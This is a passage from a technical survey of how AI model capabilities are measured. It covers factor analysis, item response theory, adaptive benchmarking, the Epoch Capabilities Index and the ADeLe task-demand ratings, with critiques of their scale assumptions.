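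The evidence on fit is mixed. On the transformed scores, plain factor analysis reproduced the correlations slightly better, with a comparative fit index of 0.984 against 0.978 for the structured model. The structured model did better on the Akaike information criterion (218,743 against 222,038, where lower is better), which rewards making the data probable and penalises extra parameters. But the structured model also uses the size of each AI model, which plain factor analysis does not. Its advantage shows that size helps account for scores, which was already clear, and not that its list of abilities is more accurate.

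Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict performance on a new task. He compared his model with the observational scaling laws that Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024. By his account, they reduced seven benchmark scores for 77 models to three principal components, which they treated as abilities. They assumed that each ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation, at a rate that depends on the model family. This let them use the results of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform on complex tasks.

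Kearns tested only their use of principal components, which do not allow for errors specific to one task. He withheld each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated abilities from the other 18. He then fitted a relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task, and used it to predict the top 20%.

| Method | Mean squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
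| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model predicted 12 of the 19 tasks better than principal components did, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from one task, working out when a person could have gone somewhere. Both methods predicted clearly better than size alone did, so benchmark scores contain useful information about a model beyond its size. Kearns didn't include plain factor analysis in this trial, so the trial doesn't show whether adding size to the factor model improves prediction.

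### What a single score misses

A general factor can account for most of the variance and still leave out information that helps predict scores. Zhu tested this by withholding each of four professional-work benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the withheld scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best. The simple average did better than the three factors with methods based on decision trees.

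The professional-work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. The extra factors also helped to predict the other benchmarks. The scores therefore contain a little more than one dimension, but there is no good evidence that the extra dimension is an ability to do professional work.

Hardy and colleagues compared possible factor structures using the answers to individual questions. With a single general factor, the statistical model gave right answers a higher predicted chance of being correct than wrong ones in about 90% of comparisons on held-out data. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Letting those separate factors correlate fitted the original data best but reduced the held-out figure to 77%, a sign that the statistical model had fitted noise.

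The benchmark factors may not be abilities, because questions in the same benchmark also share a format and a style of instruction. Even a well-supported factor can change when developers release new models, so a scale will keep its meaning only if evaluators define it independently of the model population.

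## Estimating ability and difficulty from right and wrong answers

Factor analysis usually starts from average scores on whole tests, so its results depend on the mix of easy and hard items in each test. Item response theory (IRT) instead uses individual answers to estimate each system's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale. A system that solves half of a hard test can therefore rank above one that solves three quarters of an easy test.

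### Three formulas for the chance of success

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a system has ability *θ* and an item has difficulty *b*, the chance of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. With ability 1 and difficulty 0, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7.

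Plotted against ability, the chance of success forms an S-shaped curve, and a change in difficulty slides the whole curve left or right. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, *a*, which makes the curve steeper or flatter:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

The three-parameter model adds guessing, *c*, the chance that even a very weak system answers correctly. The curve then rises from *c* instead of from zero:

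*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

The table shows how each parameter changes the chance of success for four systems.

| Item | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic item (*b* = 0, *a* = 1, *c* = 0) | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Harder (*b* = 1) | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| More discriminating (*a* = 2) | 2% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Four answer options (*c* = 0.25) | 34% | 63% | 80% | 91% |

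The more discriminating item is harder than the basic item for the weakest system and easier for the two strongest. This can't happen in the Rasch model, where all items have the same discrimination, so their order of difficulty is the same for every system. Additive conjoint measurement requires this constant order. The two-parameter model gives it up to fit items that differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones.

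### From answers to estimates

Suppose a tester knows that three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a system solves the first two but not the third. Under the Rasch model, the probability of that result is *P*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub> × (1 − *P*<sub>3</sub>). This probability is 0.27 for a system of ability 0, 0.32 for ability 1 and 0.23 for ability 2. It is highest at an ability of about 0.8, which is the maximum likelihood estimate of the system's ability.

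The difficulties are usually unknown too. One method starts with rough estimates of the abilities, uses them to estimate the difficulties, re-estimates the abilities from the difficulties, and repeats until the estimates converge. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) uses each system's accuracy as the starting estimate of its ability. Other methods estimate abilities and difficulties together.

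A system that solves every item has no finite maximum likelihood estimate of its ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable. Similarly, an item that no system solves has no finite estimate of its difficulty. Bayesian methods avoid infinite values by starting from a prior, a distribution of plausible values, but in such cases the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

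### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the model's predictions, because the gaps between them stay the same. Multiplying all abilities and difficulties by ten doesn't change the predictions either, if the tester also divides every discrimination by ten. For example, if the tester rescales by ten and then adds 100, ability 1, difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 become 110, 100 and 0.1, and the chance of success is still 73%.

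The answers therefore don't determine the zero or the unit, so the tester has to choose them. Even if the formula is correct, the result is an interval scale, not a ratio scale.

### Linking different tests

If testers analyse two tests separately, each analysis has its own zero and unit. Putting the results on a common scale requires something that the tests share, such as a few items. Suppose two shared items have difficulties of 0 and 1 in the first analysis and −1 and 1 in the second. A gap of one unit on the first scale then equals two units on the second, and the conversion is

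first scale = 0.5 × second scale + 0.5

A system with ability 3 on the second scale has ability 2 on the first. Psychometricians call this conversion linking, or equating when the converted scores are good enough to use interchangeably. In practice, they use many shared items so that an error in one item's difficulty distorts the conversion less.

AI benchmarks rarely share items, but the same systems often take several benchmarks, so the systems' abilities can link them instead. Two systems with no benchmark in common can be compared through a chain of other systems, though each step adds error.

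### Programs as test-takers

The early applications in AI treated a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, as the test-taker and each case as an item. *Data vs classifiers, who wins?* (2021) describes a 2019 paper by Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues as the most complete account of how to do this. *NASirt* (2020) summarises their interpretation of a classifier's ability as the level of difficulty at which it can still solve problems.

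They also considered items that strong classifiers fail and weak ones pass, which have negative discrimination. If *a* is −1 in the basic item above, the system with ability 2 succeeds 12% of the time and the one with ability −2 succeeds 88%. A wrong answer key can cause negative discrimination. If someone has labelled a photograph of a wolf "dog", a good classifier will answer "wolf" and lose the point, while a poor one that confuses the two animals may gain it.

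*β³-IRT* (2019) extended the method from right and wrong answers to the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct category. A classifier that is 90% sure of the correct answer gets more credit than one that is 55% sure, although the models above would count both as right.

### Short and adaptive tests

Once testers know the item parameters, they can choose the items that are most useful for a particular system. In the two-parameter model, the usefulness of an item is its Fisher information:

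*I* = *a*² *P* (1 − *P*)

An item's information is largest when the system has an even chance of solving it. With a discrimination of 1, an item that the system solves half the time has an information of 0.25, while one that it solves 99% of the time has about 0.01. About 25 of these easy items would therefore provide as much information as one well-matched item. Doubling the discrimination of a well-matched item quadruples its information.

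Computerised adaptive testing, which *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies to safety tests of AI models, repeats three steps:

1. Select the unused item with the most information at the current estimate of ability.
2. Record whether the system answers it correctly.
3. Update the estimate and return to step 1.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to follow language models during training, as they progressed from near-random to competent answers. They estimated the item parameters of six benchmarks from the answers of 102 language models, then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points in its training.

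The main check was whether a short test on one benchmark could predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same capability. A second check was how much the results zigzagged from one point in training to the next. Each row below compares the paper's method, Fluid Benchmarking, with an earlier method that uses the same number of items. The first two rows use the same earlier method, and the third and fourth each use a different one. Lower numbers are better.

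| Items | Error in rank, earlier method | Error in rank, Fluid | Zigzag, earlier method | Zigzag, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, Fluid Benchmarking gave better predictions and steadier results than random sampling with fifty times as many items. The predictions improved mainly because it used IRT abilities instead of plain accuracy, and the results were steadier because it chose items adaptively. Its advantage in prediction nearly disappears in the last row, so adaptive testing helps most when the test must be very short or the tester needs to detect small changes.

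Hofmann and colleagues also found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. Their formula allows only positive discrimination, so an item that strong models fail gets a value near zero at best, and the adaptive rule avoids it. An item that tests a skill unrelated to the rest of the benchmark would also get a low value, so someone should check such items before deleting them.

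### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses similar mathematics to compare AI models across many benchmarks. The index is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so most comparisons depend on linking through shared models. By June 2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the data as covering coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

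The formula has the same form as the two-parameter model, but each "item" is a whole benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. The slope depends partly on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark with both very easy and very hard questions has a shallow slope even if each question separates models sharply.

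Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points. At a capability of 174, the formula gives an expected score of about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can barely distinguish between models at that level.

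Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, and the unit by giving it a slope of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI instead stretches and shifts the scale so that these two models are at 130 and 150. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51 on the original scale, becomes

130 + 20 × (2.51 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 146.7

which is close to the 147.1 that Epoch AI later published from a larger dataset.

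In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which fits a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. A model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information about capability.

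Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, up from the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the highest score rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

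These numbers have meaning only in comparison with those of other models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) used tasks from Epoch AI's own work to test the two models with the highest ECI scores, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees. The index could not have predicted this, because no point on its scale represents an employee's level.

Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals. This objection is sound, and it is the same as Michell's point about the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the length of tasks that AI models can complete (*R*²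 = 0.85), which makes the spacing useful for prediction but doesn't show that equal steps are equal amounts of capability.

The ranking is better supported. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. But one large factor underlies most benchmark scores, so almost any broad mix of benchmarks should give a similar order.

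### When the test-takers change

In theory, item difficulties estimated from weak systems should match those estimated from strong systems, apart from a shift and a stretch of the scale, but only if the same items are hard for both groups. If long multiplication is harder than a history question for older language models but easier for models that work step by step, no single pair of difficulties fits both groups. Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when systems of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly.

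Estimates are especially unreliable for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models do well on them, so nearly all the scores are on the flat bottom of the curve. Refitting with later models can correct this, but it also changes published scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. By 23 October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave them 169 and 166. New benchmark results may explain part of the change, but Epoch AI notes that refitting can change a score even when a model's own results stay the same.

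A tester who wants stable scores can keep the parameters of some items or benchmarks fixed and fit new ones on the same scale. This keeps old scores from changing, but it may also preserve old errors. Whether or not parameters are fixed, scores from two datasets are hard to compare when few results connect them. According to the reference notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, but so few results connect the private and public data that its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

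The AI models in a sample are also not independent draws from a population. Fifty variants of one base model make the estimate of an item's difficulty look precise while adding little evidence about how other models would do. Testers can keep one model from each family or give related models less weight. Hofmann and colleagues excluded relatives of their six test models from the data for estimating the item parameters, so that the method couldn't benefit from data on close copies.

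### Items that belong together

Multiplying the probabilities of separate answers assumes local independence, which means that for a given ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Ten questions about the same passage often violate this assumption, since a system that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. If the ten answers are always all right or all wrong, they contain only as much information as one, and the usual formula makes the margin of error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

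Psychometricians can add a term for each group of related items, such as questions about one passage, so that a system may do unusually well or badly on that group without a change in its general ability. The separate benchmark factors that Hardy and colleagues used work in a similar way. The ECI can't add such terms within benchmarks because it uses their average scores. Ho and colleagues point out a related flaw. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight in the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They recommend collecting results for individual questions.

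### More than one ability

A single ability score also hides differences between systems with similar totals. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In Lee's comparison, Astra had the highest general score (166) and the highest mathematics score (170), but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

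Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each one:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a*<sub>1</sub>*θ*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*θ*<sub>2</sub> + … − *d*)</sup>)

where a larger *d* makes the item harder. In this version, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That is plausible when a problem has both an algebraic and a geometric solution, but less so when a system must read a question before it can calculate anything.

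Estimating more abilities also requires more data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers and fits four abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with a separate ability for each of their six benchmarks than with multidimensional models or a single ability for all six. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering are a similar compromise, since they show specialisation without the specialities having to be inferred from the data.

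### Predicting the difficulty of a new item

A new item has no estimated difficulty until systems have answered it. Testers can try it on existing models first, but this takes time and may expose the item before the real test. If every existing model fails it, testers learn that the item is hard but can't estimate how hard it is.

Explanatory item response models predict difficulty from features of the item. The best-known is the linear logistic test model, which the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973. It replaces the separate difficulty of each item with a weighted sum:

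*b<sub>i</sub>* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*q<sub>i1</sub>* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*q<sub>i2</sub>* + …

Each *q* is a feature of item *i*, and each *w* is the effect of that feature on difficulty. Suppose we estimate from earlier answers that difficulty starts at −2 and rises by 0.5 for each step of reasoning and 0.3 for each irrelevant fact. A new problem with four steps and two irrelevant facts then has a predicted difficulty of −2 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, before any system has tried it.

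Items with the same features can still differ in difficulty, so later versions add an error term for each item. The features can come from a calculation, like the complexity of the letter series in the C-test, or from ratings of how much of each ability an item demands. The weights still come from the answers of earlier systems. If a new training method makes long chains of reasoning easy, the effect of each step on difficulty will shrink, and the predicted difficulties will be too high until someone re-estimates the weights.

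## Rating the demands of tasks to measure the abilities of models

Zhou and colleagues fix their scales in advance rather than relying on earlier systems' answers. They describe each level of a demand in words, and a language model rates every question against the descriptions. They then estimate a system's abilities from that system's answers alone, so testing a new model doesn't change an old model's scores.

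Zhou and colleagues released the method as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. It is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", though strictly that name refers only to the set of 16,108 rated questions, which come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The set of rating instructions is called DeLeAn.

### From a question to an ability

In one of the questions, Miranda enlarges a picture in proportion. The original is 4 cm wide and 6 cm long, and the new one is 10 cm wide. The test-taker has to pick the new length, 15 cm, from ten options. This question contributes to a model's ability score in four steps.

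Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example tasks per level. The table shows one shortened example per level from the rubric for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction.

| Level | Example task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Recalling the name of Abraham Lincoln's father |
| 1 | Continuing the letter sequence a, c, e, g |
| 2 | Working out what "brolly" means from a sentence about rain |
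| 3 | Discovering tactics for Chinese chess by playing it, with some experience of chess |
| 4 | Learning Go after those two games, and seeing how groups of stones serve several purposes at once |
| 5+ | Predicting which grids of shapes are valid when the rules refer to themselves and apply at several scales |

For the five areas of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

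OpenAI's GPT-4o rates every question on every scale, which makes 289,944 ratings. It receives one question and one rubric at a time, reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. It rated the Miranda question at level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, which include mathematics, and no higher on any other scale. Unguessability needs no rating because it follows from the number of answer options, and for this question it is 90%.

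**Selection.** The curve for a scale uses only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one on that scale. The Miranda question therefore counts towards the curve for formal sciences, as one of 457 questions at level 2. Another question, about a 58-year-old man, has level 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), level 4 for natural sciences and level 3 for logical reasoning. It counts only towards the curve for applied sciences. If it also counted towards the curve for logical reasoning, a model that lacked the medical knowledge would seem to be bad at logic.

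**Curve.** For each level, the evaluator calculates the share of questions that the model gets right, and then fits a falling logistic curve to those shares:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*s*(*x* − *a*)</sup>)

Here *x* is the demand level, *s* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model solves 95%, 90%, 75%, 55% and 30% of the questions at levels 1 to 5, the curve crosses 50% at about 4.2, which is the model's ability. A model with an ability of 4 is therefore expected to fail half the questions at level 4.

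Levels with at least 100 questions have equal weight in the fit, and smaller levels have less. This makes the score much less sensitive than an average to the mix of easy and hard questions. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of the 3,785 questions on the curve for natural sciences, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating the 699 questions at level 5 hundreds of times would push its accuracy below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

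### How closely the raters agree

Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's work. They took 50 questions per scale, and three of them rated each question separately. Where their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided. Their measure of agreement compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

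*r*<sub>WG</sub> = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

The agreement index is 1 when all ratings are identical and about 0 when they are random, and researchers generally consider anything above 0.7 good. It averaged 0.83 among the human raters before their discussion, and 0.86 between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's.

These figures are consistent with many small errors. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of 2.92, while two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5 and so score 0.83. GPT-4o could match the consensus on a fifth of the questions, miss by one level on all the others and still average 0.86. The ratings can therefore separate easy questions from hard ones, but a gap of one level between two questions may be a rating error.

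GPT-4o also makes larger errors. It rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, but the human raters gave it 0, presumably because biology belongs to the natural sciences scale.

The results don't depend much on the choice of GPT-4o as the rater. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and its ratings agreed with the human consensus almost as well (0.83). They also shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, which shouldn't change any of the demands, and the agreement between GPT-4o's old and new ratings was 0.92.

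A worry that is harder to resolve is that GPT-4o has to rate questions it can't solve, and it may misjudge them. If it did, its rating errors should correlate with its wrong answers. The correlation averages −0.06 across the scales, which is reassuring. But it ranges from −0.35 to 0.38 on individual scales, each with only 50 questions, so the check could easily miss a problem on one of them. Using human raters instead would not be simple, because some of the questions were also beyond the five authors' expertise, and the authors usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that speed, one person would need about 3,000 to 6,000 hours to rate everything.

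### What benchmarks demand

Rating a benchmark's questions makes it possible to check whether they test the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. A benchmark is sensitive if its questions cover a wide range of levels on the scale for that ability, with a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is specific if the mean is below 2 on every other scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions, and six didn't have enough spread on any scale.

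| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | Scales with enough spread |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences and of social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge, finding patient data, arithmetic | Attention and scan |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning and abstraction, but also attention and identifying relevant information |

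The finding that no benchmark passed depends on strict thresholds. Nearly all six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad are rated 4 or 5 for reasoning, and such a narrow range would fail the sensitivity test, although the problems clearly require hard reasoning. Few realistic questions could keep every other demand low, since even a pure logic problem has to be read. The authors also had to translate each benchmark's claims into their own scales. The individual mismatches are more convincing. If the questions in a test of logical reasoning differ mainly in how much law or history they require, a higher score may just reflect more knowledge.

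The ratings also help with the dispute about whether language models can reason. The table shows how one model did on four benchmarks that people cite as tests of reasoning. The model is a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Levels 0 to 2 for reasoning, little knowledge |
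| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Mostly level 3 for reasoning, high for formal sciences |
| GPQA | 59.1% | About level 3 for reasoning, high for natural and applied sciences |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Mostly level 4 for reasoning, high for formal sciences |

Someone could conclude that the model reasons well or that it can't reason, depending on whether they saw only the first score or only the last. Its estimated abilities are 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction. These put the harder OlymMATH set close to the model's limit, which fits the large fall in its score between the two sets. But if reasoning were the only obstacle, a model with those abilities should solve about half of the level-4 questions, not 13%. High demands for mathematical knowledge, novelty and length probably account for some of the difference.

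The argument about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, also centres on length. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and found that success collapsed as the number of discs grew. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to volume, because the ratings for reasoning stay in the middle of the scale. Small chances of error accumulate, as they do in a question made up of ten simple additions. Three discs take 7 moves and ten discs take 1,023, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish the small puzzle in 99% of attempts and the large one in only 36%. One could reply that carrying out a long procedure without a slip is part of reasoning. The scales can't settle that question of definition, but they make it explicit by rating volume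 and reasoning separately.

### Profiles of fifteen models

Zhou and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama 3 family and four of the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The weakest, OpenAI's Babbage-002, solved 10% of the questions, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, solved 84%.

Ability in areas of knowledge depended mostly on model size, so large models scored high and small or distilled ones low. The reasoning models did better on quantitative and logical reasoning and on abstraction. They also did better at identifying relevant information and at mind modelling, and this was true even of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the largest model did little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

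These patterns match the expected effects of the training methods, which counts in favour of the scales, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer and the others only 2,000, so some of the advantage may come from having room to finish. The study also didn't include the original Qwen models from which DeepSeek made the distilled ones. Comparing each pair would have separated the effect of the reasoning training from other differences between the families. The result for mind modelling, which surprised the authors, rests on few questions, with 13 at level 5 for the OpenAI models.

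### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which questions a model will fail. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of success from a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability.

They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model solved than to a random question it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question also gives 0.5, because every question gets the same chance.

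The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks that the predictor had never seen, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks. A 
predictor that used the average of the question's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) fell to 0.74. On new benchmarks, the scores of both dropped more than those of the predictor based on demand ratings.

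The probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that models succeeded on close to 70% of the questions with a predicted success rate of 70%. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. On familiar tasks, the gap was 4 points for the fine-tuned Llama and 3 for the word embeddings.

Zhou and colleagues also tried simpler sets of ratings, which help to show where the predictive power comes from.

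| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the last row, GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The 19 measures beat that single rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. The six most useful measures do almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks, although the researchers used the same data to help choose those six. The researchers keep the full list because the most useful measures differ between model families. The predictions are good evidence that the ratings contain information about difficulty, but much weaker evidence that there are 18 separate abilities.

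The random forest learns directly from each model's successes and failures, without using the ability scores. A separate formula in the supplement uses the scores by subtracting the demand from the ability on each scale and turning each difference into a probability with a standard logistic curve. It then combines these probabilities with unguessability in an average that weights the lowest values more heavily. The formula's average AUROC was 0.76 with the best of three settings, and its predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points. So the ability profile predicts success, but only slightly better than the single difficulty rating, which had the advantage of a classifier trained on each model's results.

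### Whether the levels form a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, on which a question at level 6 has twice the demand of one at level 3. A ratio scale requires equal steps between levels and a zero that means no demand.

They define the levels by imagining groups of people. A question is at level *l* if a random group of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. (The paper takes the highest *l* that meets this condition, but larger groups always meet it more easily, so it must mean the lowest.) If a share *p* of people can answer the question, the lowest share that still qualifies for level *l* solves

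1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10<sup>*l*</sup></sup> = 0.95

From level 2 up, this share is very close to 3 in 10<sup>*l*</sup>. The table also gives the log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Level | Lowest share of people who succeed | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 26% | −1.1 |
| 2 | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| 3 | 0.30% | −5.8 |
| 4 | 0.030% | −8.1 |
| 5 | 0.0030% | −10.4 |

From level 2 upwards, each step divides the share by ten and lowers the log odds by 2.3. If the ratings followed this definition, the steps would be equal in log odds, as an interval scale requires.

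But the paper also says that doubling the level halves the log odds of success, which contradicts the definition. At level 2 the log odds are −3.5. Halving them gives −1.7, a success rate of 15%, so questions at level 4 would be easier than questions at level 2. Perhaps the intended claim is that the log odds *against* success double. This is closer, but they rise by a factor of 3.3 from level 1 to level 2, and by a factor of 2.3 from level 2 to level 4 (from 3.5 to 8.1). They would double exactly only if half of all people succeeded at level 0, and then level 0 would not mean an absence of demand.

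The curves for AI models don't follow the rule either. On a logistic curve, the log odds of success fall by a fixed amount per level. If a model has an ability of 4 and its curve has a steepness of 1, the log odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2, and 0 at level 4. Such a curve gives a clear meaning to the differences between levels but not to their ratios.

The actual ratings are even more loosely connected to the definition. GPT-4o compares a question with descriptions such as "basic", "moderate" and "substantial", and nobody measured how many people could solve it. Under the definition, each level from 2 upwards covers a tenfold range of success rates, so whole-number ratings can't show whether two questions at level 3 differ more than a question at level 3 and another at level 4.

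The ratings can be far from the definition, as one example shows. A celebrity is the subject of gossip. If she stays silent, people will believe it, and if she denies it, it will spread further. The test-taker must choose which of four statements follows. Both GPT-4o and the human raters gave this question level 5 for mind modelling. By the definition, at most about 3 people in 10,000 should answer it correctly, but a quarter would do so by guessing. Any definition that counts correct answers needs a correction for guessing when it covers multiple-choice questions. Even with that correction, it is hard to believe that the question is so difficult, and GPT-4o answered it correctly.

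The zero is also uncertain. The battery has no questions with level 0 on every scale, so the researchers never observed how models perform on such questions, and the curves of weak models start well below 100% because those models often don't follow the instructions. To avoid negative abilities, the researchers define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 onwards. This area is almost the same as the 50% point for strong models, but not for weak ones. With a steepness of 1, a model whose 50% point is 4 has an area of 4.02, and one whose 50% point is 0.5 has an area of 0.97. The first model is therefore eight times as able when measured by the 50% point, but only about four times as able when measured by area.

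Zhou and colleagues defend their approach by noting that researchers often treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. That convention is about which statistics work well enough in practice, and it doesn't make the steps between levels equal. The prediction results don't show that the steps are equal either, because a random forest only uses whether a rating is above or below a cut-off. Relabelling the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 would leave its predictions unchanged. A logistic regression, which does use the distances between levels, did somewhat worse, at 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, though it also can't represent interactions between demands.

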